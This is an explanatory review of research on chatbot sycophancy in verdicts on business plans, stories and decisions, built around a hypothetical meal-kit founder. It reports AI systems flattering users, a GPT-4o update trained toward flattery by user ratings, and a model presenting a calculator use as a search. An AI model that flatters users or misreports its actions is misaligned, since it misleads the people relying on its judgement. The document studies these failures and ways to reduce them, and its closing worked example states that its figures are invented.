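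This would explain why the ordinary chatbot brought people together. Both groups got useful information from it and ignored the amount of flattery they were used to. The more sycophantic version flattered them more than that, and the extra flattery roughly cancelled the effect of the information. It also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often on objective tasks, so it had less information to offer.

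People who used AI tools at least weekly moved closer together than those who used them less (p = 0.02), which also supports this account. Experience may have taught them how much to discount the AI's advice, but frequent users may differ in other ways. The researchers also infer the discount from people's choices and describe their tests of the explanation as exploratory. They found little evidence for some alternative explanations. For example, longer chats did not narrow the gap more, and opposing arguments did not work better when they came with more supporting ones.

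The formula also leaves out two limits of subtraction. A user can't recover an argument that the chatbot never mentions. And if the chatbot gives nearly every plan full marks, as some judge models did with stories, subtracting 2 points from each still doesn't show which plan is better.

Other chatbots would probably have had similar effects, judging by their first replies. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

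### Why these results can all hold

The experiments differ in what people could use instead of the chatbot, what the chatbot could tell them, and how the researchers measured the result.

| Task | Alternative to the chatbot | What the chatbot offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia forecast | Discussion with peers | Past trends, without current market data | Accuracy for one price |
| Number puzzle | Random examples | Examples that fitted the guess | Finding the rule, and confidence |
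| Personal conflict | A less agreeable chatbot | An opinion based on one side's account | Conviction, and willingness to make amends |
| Thirty decisions | No advice | Facts and arguments, mostly on the user's side | Gap between opposite leanings, and accuracy |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results probably comes from differences in what the chatbot's advice was compared with. An ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice and still be worse than unbiased evidence or a group of sceptical colleagues. A founder may gain from asking one if they would otherwise have consulted nobody, but may lose if they ask it instead of a friend in the delivery trade.

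The experiments also differed in how much useful information the chatbot could give. A chatbot can calculate a tax bill, and one that gives 62% of its arguments to the user's side still gives 38% to the other, which may include something the user had overlooked. In the number puzzle, an example that fitted the user's guess could not show that the guess was wrong. A chatbot asked about a quarrel is usually given only one side's account, and nobody can look up what Nvidia's price will be in a month.

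Advice can bring optimists and pessimists closer together while making everyone less accurate, for example by leaving all their forecasts too high. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure would not detect a shift common to both groups, because it cancels out. If ChatGPT had raised every manager's forecast by exactly $5, the gap between optimists and pessimists would have stayed the same, and the measure would have shown no change.

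The findings on trust are also compatible. Cheng's participants preferred an agreeable chatbot to one that avoided agreeing too readily. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary version (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable. People may like some agreement without wanting more than chatbots already give them.

Both experiments also suggest that compliments matter less than content. When Cheng and colleagues kept the content of the replies but made the delivery more neutral, the results did not change. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at MIT are now testing how different levels of sycophancy affect people's decisions. They distinguish verbal sycophancy,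 such as praise and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. If content does matter more, the founder is at greater risk from a courier cost that the chatbot leaves out than from the word "brilliant".

### Screening other people's ideas

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on people who used AI verdicts to judge other people's ideas. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social enterprises. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next stage. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 without an explanation, and a recommendation with a written explanation.

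Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When GPT-4 explained a recommendation, they followed it 12 percentage points more often on criteria that called for personal judgement, but the explanation made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts responded much as the others did, so knowing the field didn't protect them from a persuasive explanation.

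Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 of these decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They found that screeners made better decisions with a recommendation, explained or not, than without one. Explanations made them more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a newer version of the study, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Explanations made screeners especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more entries that an independent panel of experts would have passed.

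The study could judge decisions only against that panel's opinion, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have worked. It still gives the founder reason for caution, because chatbots usually explain their verdicts. Shergadwala's models repeated their verdicts but changed their reasons, so a convincing explanation may have had little to do with the verdict.

Screeners sometimes overruled GPT-4. When it recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, those who clicked on more of the material were more likely to overrule it. Looking more closely may have made them doubt the recommendation, or they may have looked more closely because they already doubted it.

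### Business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes an experiment that measured revenue and profit for a few hundred small business owners in Kenya. A randomly selected group received an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4. The others received a standard business guide, so the experiment compared the AI with another source of advice. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no statistically detectable effect on average.

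That average seems to combine two opposite effects. In the working paper, owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with the AI adviser, while owners of struggling businesses did about 8% worse. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* gives the loss as nearly 10%. If the two groups were the same size, a 15% gain and an 8% loss would average to a gain of only 3.5%, which is hard to detect when small firms' sales vary so much. For a typical business from each group, the ratio of the stronger one's performance to the weaker one's would grow by a factor of 1.15/0.92, or 1.25.

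Businesses that start out badly often recover somewhat without help, and very successful ones often slip back. Random assignment accounts for this, because the same would happen to owners who had only the guide. Results for subgroups are still less certain than results for a whole experiment. Newer models might also give better advice than GPT-4 did.

The two groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. The meal-kit founder has no sales record yet, so she can't tell which group she resembles. If she asked the chatbot because she didn't trust her own judgement of the plan, she may also struggle to judge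 its advice.

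## Evidence from deployed chatbots, surveys and individual cases

Developers' reports, surveys and personal accounts show that misleading verdicts reach people who use chatbots outside experiments. They can't show how often this happens, because people tend to report the striking cases. They also can't show whether a verdict caused a loss, because nobody knows what the person would have done without it.

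### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

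A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply about the meal-kit plan 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the users' signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply wins when

$$6(1-w) + 9w > 8(1-w) + 5w$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above one-third. The main signal still prefers the frank reply, but it no longer decides the outcome. Users also give their ratings too early to know whether a verdict was right. The founder would click on the thumb minutes after reading the reply, long before she had sold any meal kits.

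OpenAI had three chances to notice the problem before release. Its standard tests generally showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, stated preferences and usage, so they are badly suited to catching a model that pleases people too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy.

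OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The Decoder, a news site, reports that management overrode the concerns to prioritise engagement metrics. The positive signals and the engagement metrics could be the same figures, since people use a model more when they like it.

OpenAI watched the new model for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison showing that the new instructions told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and dropped a line about matching the user's "vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this line hadn't caused the problem. According to The Decoder, the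 restored model also had problems with sycophancy.

Willison also quotes ChatGPT's reply to a Reddit user who proposed, apparently as a joke, to sell "shit on a stick". The chatbot called the idea "genius" and praised the user for thinking through production, safety and marketing. According to the title of the Reddit post, it also recommended investing $30,000. The user saw that the advice was absurd, and nothing in Willison's account suggests that anyone invested the money. A founder with a merely mediocre plan would have found it harder to see that the same praise was worthless.

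### How OpenAI tests new models now

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method OpenAI has since developed to preview a model on real conversations. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often the replacements contain each kind of undesired behaviour.

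OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and predicted the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour for GPT-5.4 before its release. Across several releases, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, the prediction might have been 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold.

This method addresses one weakness of the 2025 tests, because the requests come from ordinary users rather than researchers. It can also reveal problems that nobody had listed in advance. OpenAI reports that an automated search of the simulated replies would have exposed one before release, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a search. It is less clear whether the method would catch flattery. In its announcement, OpenAI gives lying about tools and disallowed sexual content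 as examples of the 20 and does not mention sycophancy, though it notes that the method could measure any behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the accompanying paper, adds that the sample leaves out conversations with file attachments, which would exclude a founder who uploads her plan and a novelist who uploads a manuscript. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how a new model's flattery might build up over several.

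OpenAI also looks for unexpected failures in conversations with deployed models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find these failures from how users respond. This may work better for errors that annoy people than for flattery, since a user who enjoys an undeserved compliment is unlikely to complain.

### Sycophancy in a sample of Claude conversations

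Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the most direct measurement of sycophancy in ordinary use. The company took a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier labeled about 38,000 of these (6%) as requests for personal guidance, such as "Should I…?" Of those requests, 26% concerned work and careers, which is about 1.5% of the filtered conversations, and 11% concerned personal finance.

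These figures don't show how often people ask for a verdict on their work, because Anthropic counted only questions about what someone should do in their own life and left out requests for information or general opinions. "Should I leave my job to sell meal kits?" would count, but "Is this plan any good?" might not, and a request to critique a short story probably wouldn't.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the guidance conversations for sycophancy. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The grader classed 9% of the conversations as sycophantic, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

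Mistakes by the grader could make the true rate higher or lower. If it detects a share $s$ of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, an observed rate of 9% implies a true rate of

$$\frac{0.09 - f}{s - f}$$

If the grader caught 80% of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the true rate would be 5.3%. If it caught half and wrongly flagged 1%, the true rate would be 16%. Anthropic checked a small subset of the grading by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A grader from the same family as the chatbot may also miss flattery that a person would notice.

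Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user didn't. Relationship conversations had more sycophancy and also more pushback (21%, against 15% in other conversations, by Anthropic's figures), but that would account for less than one of the nine percentage points. The definition of sycophancy may account for more, because one criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which it could fail only in conversations where the user challenged it.

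Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to write artificial conversations about relationships for training newer models. It tested each new model by giving it part of a real conversation in which an earlier model had been sycophantic, and presenting the earlier model's replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and also improved in other areas. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Anthropic also changed other things between the two models, and does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

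### Why measurements of the same chatbot differ

Outside researchers have reported much higher figures for ChatGPT than Anthropic has for Claude, though the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT in its ordinary chat window and found that ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The researchers counted every instance in conversations designed to test for delusional spirals, whereas Anthropic counted how many ordinary requests for guidance received any sycophantic response.

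A chatbot can also change while keeping its name. When the same researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through its developer interface in August, negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. In October, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by about the same ratio. If the founder got different verdicts in the summer and autumn, she may in effect have consulted two different models.

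The way a person reaches a model may matter, even on the same day. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.3, in their chat windows and through their developers' interfaces, and found that their social sycophancy differed between the two. Researchers often use the developers' interface because it is easier to automate, so their results may not apply exactly to the chatbot the founder uses.

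### Founders whose assumptions come back to them

Surveys suggest that many people in business consult AI. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of entrepreneurs in which 47% of those who had founded a business in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023. That figure covers every use, from writing advertisements to drafting contracts. LaMontagne cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 74% of senior executives trusted AI more than family and friends for advice. SAP sells AI products, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison is also a weak test of trust in AI, because an executive's family may know little about the business.

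Lu, Zhao and Zheng reviewed 112 articles published between 2023 and July 2026, some about entrepreneurs and others about related activities such as learning and creative work. They describe an "illusion of objectivity", in which founders mistake a structured and confident answer for a well-founded one. In a problem-solving study they cite, by Krupp and colleagues, participants accepted more than half of the AI's incorrect answers.

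The review also describes a loop in which founders' beliefs shape their questions and the answers then reinforce those beliefs. A founder who asks, "Why will busy parents subscribe to my meal kits?", or who asks only for success stories, invites only answers that support her idea.

The main evidence for this loop is a detailed study of one company. In *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, D'Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) followed a startup developing a tool to help job seekers present themselves to employers. Over about seven months, they held 16 interviews with its two founders and four outside advisers, and examined internal documents.

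At first, the founders used AI to look for new applications of their expertise in corporate storytelling, and it suggested a gap in the market among job seekers. One founder was "very impressed by the quality of output" and found some of the answers hard to question. With their advisers' help, the founders asked for sources, tried alternative scenarios and compared the results with established frameworks. Early research and interviews with job seekers supported the idea that many people struggle to describe their careers persuasively.

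The founders then had AI play imaginary customers and interviewed them about the product. An adviser noticed that one founder's questions were biased, and the founder acknowledged the risk of steering the conversation towards existing beliefs. They then created an artificial interviewer that followed a standard protocol. This may have reduced the founder's influence on the questions, but the answers still came from a language model rather than potential customers.

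The study shows that founders can fall into the loop and that at least two of them noticed it, but not how common the loop is or how much harm it does. D'Angelo and colleagues relied largely on what participants told them, and did not compare the imaginary customers' answers with real sales. The startup also paid its advisers, who had some reason to speak well of a process they had helped run.

Broader data on new businesses are consistent with overconfidence but don't establish it. According to the review, Kim and colleagues found that solo founders launched more products after ChatGPT's release, but that their share of the highest-ranked products didn't grow. More of the solo launches also went 12 months without an update. Some of those founders may have believed a chatbot that overrated their idea. Others may have tried an idea because AI had made it cheap to build, and given it up without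 losing much.

The experiment with Kenyan business owners is better evidence of a loss. According to the review, the weaker owners tended to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. But this links the loss to advice on running a business, not to a verdict on whether to start one.

### Individual users and writers

Chatbot users have described contradictions much like the founder's. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online posts about ChatGPT and found complaints that it would give one answer and then "completely reverse itself the next time". Some users reported that Claude or Gemini had criticised prompts that ChatGPT praised. One user pretended to be a different person to see whether the answer would change. People who never suspected flattery had no reason to write such posts, so the sample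 leaves out those whom flattery misled most.

Some chatbot praise is extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in its logs attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot wrote that a user's idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). The logs came from people who had experienced delusional spirals, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary users, but it does show that a chatbot can keep up such praise across much of a real person's conversations.

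Even mild praise for creative work can be too vague to be useful. ChatGPT described the writer Amanda Guinzburg's work as "clear" and "intimate". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that these words are generically positive and leave out the relevant specifics. They would suit thousands of essays, so they can't help a writer decide which essay to submit or which paragraph to cut.

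In another example from Anthropic's own users, someone wanted Claude to validate their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied with excessive flattery. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, declined to estimate it because it had too little information. Anthropic had only the transcript, so it could not tell whether the writer believed the first answer or acted on it.

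## Tests of ways to get a more dependable verdict

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how some people who complained online about ChatGPT's flattery tried to stop it. Some told the chatbot to challenge weak ideas, and one switched to open questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. Researchers have tested versions of both remedies and several others. Each addresses a particular error, and some cause new errors.

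### Telling the model not to flatter

Instructions to be objective reduced the effect of users' remarks in Naveed and Fain's study but didn't remove it. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested two instructions against sycophancy, called "reflective" and "assertive", on two small open models that gave feedback on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems. The table shows the positivity of the feedback as a percentage.

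| Model and work | No instruction | Reflective | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 47.3 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arguments | 54.5 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | 46.4 | 28.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 33.8 | 24.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arguments | 50.0 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, poems | 42.9 | 35.7 | 10.7 |

Feedback usually became less positive, but neither instruction was reliably better than the other. The assertive instruction made no difference to Llama's comments on poems but removed most of the positivity from Qwen's. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 arguments and 28 poems, so a single comment could change a figure by about four points. Less positive feedback also isn't necessarily more accurate, since a model that condemned every poem would score zero.

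The instructions also had side effects. The reflective one lowered Llama's score on a test of general knowledge from 62.4% to 37.2%, and Qwen's from 39.6% to 22.4%. Larger models may be less affected. On factual questions, Llama gave in to users who merely wanted a particular answer in 57.7% of cases without the reflective instruction and 4.3% with it. When the user also argued for the wrong answer, the share fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%. Such an instruction might therefore protect the founder when she writes "I really want this to work", but do little when she adds that busy parents have no time to cook.

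When instructions made four leading models less willing to adopt a user's suggestion, the models also became less willing to adopt one from a credible source, and the two declines were correlated at 0.87. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for methods that change a model's training. So a chatbot that has stopped deferring to the founder may also ignore the courier's real price list.

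### Asking a question instead of stating a view

Changing the request can work better than adding a rule. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health. The team rewrote each question as several statements with the same content, including a plain claim, one beginning "I believe that…" and one beginning "I am convinced that…". Three models replied to the questions and statements, and two of those models graded all the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

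Replies to questions had sycophancy scores close to zero. Replies to statements scored higher, and their scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. The researchers then tested three remedies on the statements. Their statistical model measures effects in log-odds, so a drop of $d$ multiplies the odds of a higher score by $e^{-d}$.

| Remedy | Drop in log-odds | Odds of a higher score multiplied by |
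|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Having the model reword the statement as a question, then answer | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Having another model reword it, so that the answering model sees only the question | 1.68 | 0.19 |

The best result came when the answering model never saw the user's opinion. The founder can get the same benefit by asking "Is this plan likely to cover its costs?" instead of saying "I'm convinced this plan will work". But the study covered single replies on personal topics, not stories or business plans, and it measured whether the replies flattered the user rather than whether they were right. Baseline sycophancy was also low, with a median score of 1.

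Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a remedy for users who do reveal their view. They added a hint such as "It is probably not the case" to contested yes-or-no questions and measured sycophancy as

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hint towards yes})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hint towards no})}$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the hint made no difference. Telling six models not to be sycophantic helped some of them and made at least one worse. The alternative was a set of worked examples in which a model considers what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, then what it would answer with no hint at all, and only then decides. With the strongest hints, this cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. In other words, it had been about 25 times as likely to say yes after a hint towards yes, and the hint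 now made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, did so even more.

### Leaving out who wrote the work

Hiding authorship is meant to avoid the kinder feedback that models give when a user says "I wrote this". The experiments on feedback sycophancy support it indirectly, because they show the effect of including that remark. Dubois and colleagues ran the nearest test of a remedy, in which the model first changed "I believe" to "the user believes". This lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score by only 21%, while a plain instruction lowered them by 50% on the same statements. Rewording a claim of ownership is therefore a poor substitute for leaving it out. It also seems wise to leave out whether a person or an AI wrote the work, because such labels strongly affected the models in Haverals and Martin's study.

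Not telling the chatbot who wrote a piece doesn't work if it has memory of earlier conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models talk to users who described a painful event and asked for kindness. The models could save notes for later conversations. In a new conversation, the models compared two poems, believing that the user had written the weaker one. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the weaker poem 52.5% of the time without notes and 84.0% of the time with them. The founder's new conversations are fully separate from her earlier ones only if she switches memory off or uses a temporary chat.

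### Demanding harsh criticism

Liang and colleagues also tested the notes that models wrote after a user complained that uncritical feedback had led to a failed exam or a similar setback. Without the notes, no model alleged flaws in more than 4% of 40 sound arguments. With them, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. When the user's poem was the better of two, Opus 4.7 preferred it 55% of the time without the notes and 24% with them.

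These invented faults make real ones harder to recognise. Without notes, Fable 5 caught about 81% of the fallacies in a separate set of faulty arguments, so an alleged flaw multiplied the odds that an argument was faulty by at least 81/4, or about 20. With notes, an alleged flaw would multiply those odds by only 100/53.9, or about 1.9, even if the model caught every fallacy. The comparison is rough because the faulty and sound arguments came from different collections.

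In that experiment the demand for rigour came from an earlier conversation, whereas *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put it in the request itself. Twelve models judged 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The researchers had used the reviewers' scores to class the proposals as sound or weak. The strict instruction told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last two rows of the table apply Bayes' rule to the average approval rates.

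| | Ordinary instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Effect of an approval on the odds that a proposal is sound | × 1.24 | × 1.82 |
| Effect of a rejection on those odds | × 0.32 | × 0.80 |

Telling the models to be strict made an approval better evidence that a proposal was sound, but a rejection much weaker evidence that it was weak. The average of the success rates for approving sound proposals and rejecting weak ones hardly changed (58.9% and 58.2%, where guessing gives 50%). On average, the instruction changed the models' standard for approval without making them better at telling good proposals from bad.

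Models reacted very differently to the strict instruction. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3% on the same average. The reviewers had read full papers with results and the models hadn't, which may excuse some of the errors. But 12 researchers who saw only the proposals rated 327 of them, and under the ordinary instruction the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers rated weak.

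### Fixed criteria and examples of known quality

A list of criteria is meant to replace vague words such as "good", which a model may interpret differently each time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judge models agreed more consistently on things they could observe directly, such as whether a reply refused a request, than on subtler qualities. Criteria can also expose flattery. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a scoring system for training models that lists sycophancy as a separate item, which let the researchers see when the system was rewarding it. Raising the penalty for sycophancy narrowed the gap between the ratings the same work received when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it.

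Even with criteria, a model may miss what matters. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether judges ignore changes that should make no difference and respond to changes in meaning. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. They tended to detect when a claim became broader, but mostly not when it became more definite. If the founder changed "we may reach 1,000 subscribers" to "we will reach 1,000 subscribers", such a judge might not respond to the change.

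Giving a judge model examples of known quality can help when criteria alone don't. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared reviews of the scientific literature on topics they knew. The reviews came from nine AI systems and human authors. A judge model then made 500 of the same comparisons using the same five criteria. For overall usefulness, the rank correlation between the model's and the experts' orderings of the ten sources was only 0.467.

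The researchers next gave the judge earlier comparisons with similar topics or structure, along with expert-written research suggestions. The correlation rose to 0.792 for overall usefulness and from 0.430 to 0.842 for the quality of research suggestions, but only from 0.552 to 0.576 for coverage of the literature. Matched examples worked better than the same number of random ones. These correlations are for ranking ten sources, which is easier than judging one draft, and all the main tests concerned AI research.

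The founder has no such collection of expert verdicts. She could paste in two other meal-kit plans whose outcomes she knows, with the names removed, and ask how hers compares. This suggestion is an inference from the literature-review results. Its known risks are that the model may recognise the companies and that the order of the plans may affect its answer.

### Asking several models

Using a panel of models is meant to reduce errors that only one of them makes. Doshi and colleagues got closer to business experts' verdicts by combining many model verdicts, probably in part because this cancelled large effects of the order in which options were shown. Kohli's nine models were worth about two independent votes, and combining them helped little on questions about how two sentences relate. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member,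 and 77.7% on another set, compared with 84.2%. However, users rarely know in advance which model is best.

Kohli still found unanimous verdicts more reliable than split ones. On the first set, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those, while the panel's majority was right on about 63% of the rest. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

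Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they share a bias. For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. On days when all three gave the same stock either a Buy or a Sell, all three gave it a Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent voters.

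The models' results could correlate this highly even if the models reasoned differently. If three models always say Buy, they are all right when the price rises and all wrong when it falls, whatever they know about the company. When the models unanimously said Buy, they were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than the stocks rose overall, so their agreement may have contained some information. This is one person's record of mostly technology stocks over nine months, and it leaves out days when a model recommended holding. The founder faces the same problem if three chatbots call her plan promising. She could show them a plan with an obvious fatal flaw, such as a price below the cost of the ingredients. If they call that promising too, their agreement about her own plan means very little.

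*LitReview Arena* compares a judge model with experts. The table shows how often pairs of judges agreed. In the figures for the judge model and the experts, a case counts as half an agreement when the experts had no preference.

| Criterion | Judge model and experts | Two experts | Two judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.747 |
| Research suggestions | 0.620 | 0.556 | 0.739 |
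| Overall usefulness | 0.606 | 0.861 | 0.747 |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the high agreement between models as a shared preference for polish over substance. The evidence is clearest for overall usefulness, where the experts largely agreed with one another but the models agreed on a different verdict. Experts ranked the human authors first of the ten sources, while the judge model ranked them eighth. On the other two criteria, the experts disagreed so much among themselves that the judge model matched them about as well as another expert would have.

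Models can also agree with each other where experts have a real dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. Their agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, because one of them read the contested answers differently from the other two. Three leading models reached 0.77, and none of 26 models consistently reproduced the minority reading. A panel of models can also be lenient as a group. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports that four recent models all scored simulated counselling sessions 1.17 to 1.93 points higher overall than experts did.

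### Reading a contradiction

Yagubyan separates four sources of uncertainty in a model's verdict: chance variation between runs, consistent biases such as a preference for the first option, the wording of the request, and the choice of model. A user can often tell which one caused two verdicts to conflict by changing one thing at a time.

If identical requests in separate conversations produce different verdicts, either the case is close or the question is vague. Asking a more specific question should help distinguish the two. If "Is this plan good?" splits the runs evenly but "Will this plan cover its costs within a year?" gets the same answer every time, the first question was probably too vague. If the more specific question also splits the runs, the model has no clear preference, and a bare majority deserves little weight.

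When a verdict changes with the framing, both answers depend on what the user said, so counting them as one vote for and one against makes no sense. Either answer may still contain a fact worth checking.

When two models consistently disagree, they are often applying different standards. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public services, ran each of its judge models ten times on the same answers. Scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between one judge's ten runs. On faithfulness to a source, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. *FinReasoning* (2026) found a similar gap between two judges of financial reports. They ranked the systems in much the same order, but one was stricter throughout, and they differed most on weak and borderline work. Two chatbots that disagree about a single plan may therefore agree about which of two plans is better,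 and asking both to compare the plans would show whether they do.

In each case the reasons are more useful than the count of verdicts, because the founder can check some of the reasons. A disagreement that depends on one checkable number is easier to resolve than it first appears. Nobody has tested this way of sorting reasons as a complete procedure, and models can give reasons that had little to do with their verdicts. Checking a claim is still worthwhile, because its truth doesn't depend on why the model made it.

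### The meal-kit plan worked through

The founder has one verdict of "promising" and one of "weak". She switches off the chatbot's memory and writes a neutral request: "Is this business plan likely to cover its costs within a year? Answer 'promising' or 'weak', and list the assumptions your answer depends on." The results, prices and rates below are all invented.

| Step | Invented result | Basis for the step |
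|---|---|---|
| Neutral request, five new conversations | "Promising" 3, "weak" 2 | Researchers have tested neutral questions on personal topics, and repeated runs as a measure of consistency |
| One run saying "I'm convinced this will work" | "Promising" | Researchers have tested opposite framings on contested questions; using them to gather arguments is inference |
| One run saying "I'm convinced this will fail" | "Weak" | As above |
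| Neutral request to another developer's model, five runs | "Weak" 5 | Researchers have tested panels, which share many errors |
| List of claims that can be checked | Courier price, cost of winning a customer, cancellations | Inference |
| Trial with 40 households | 19 order a fifth box | Inference from ordinary statistics |

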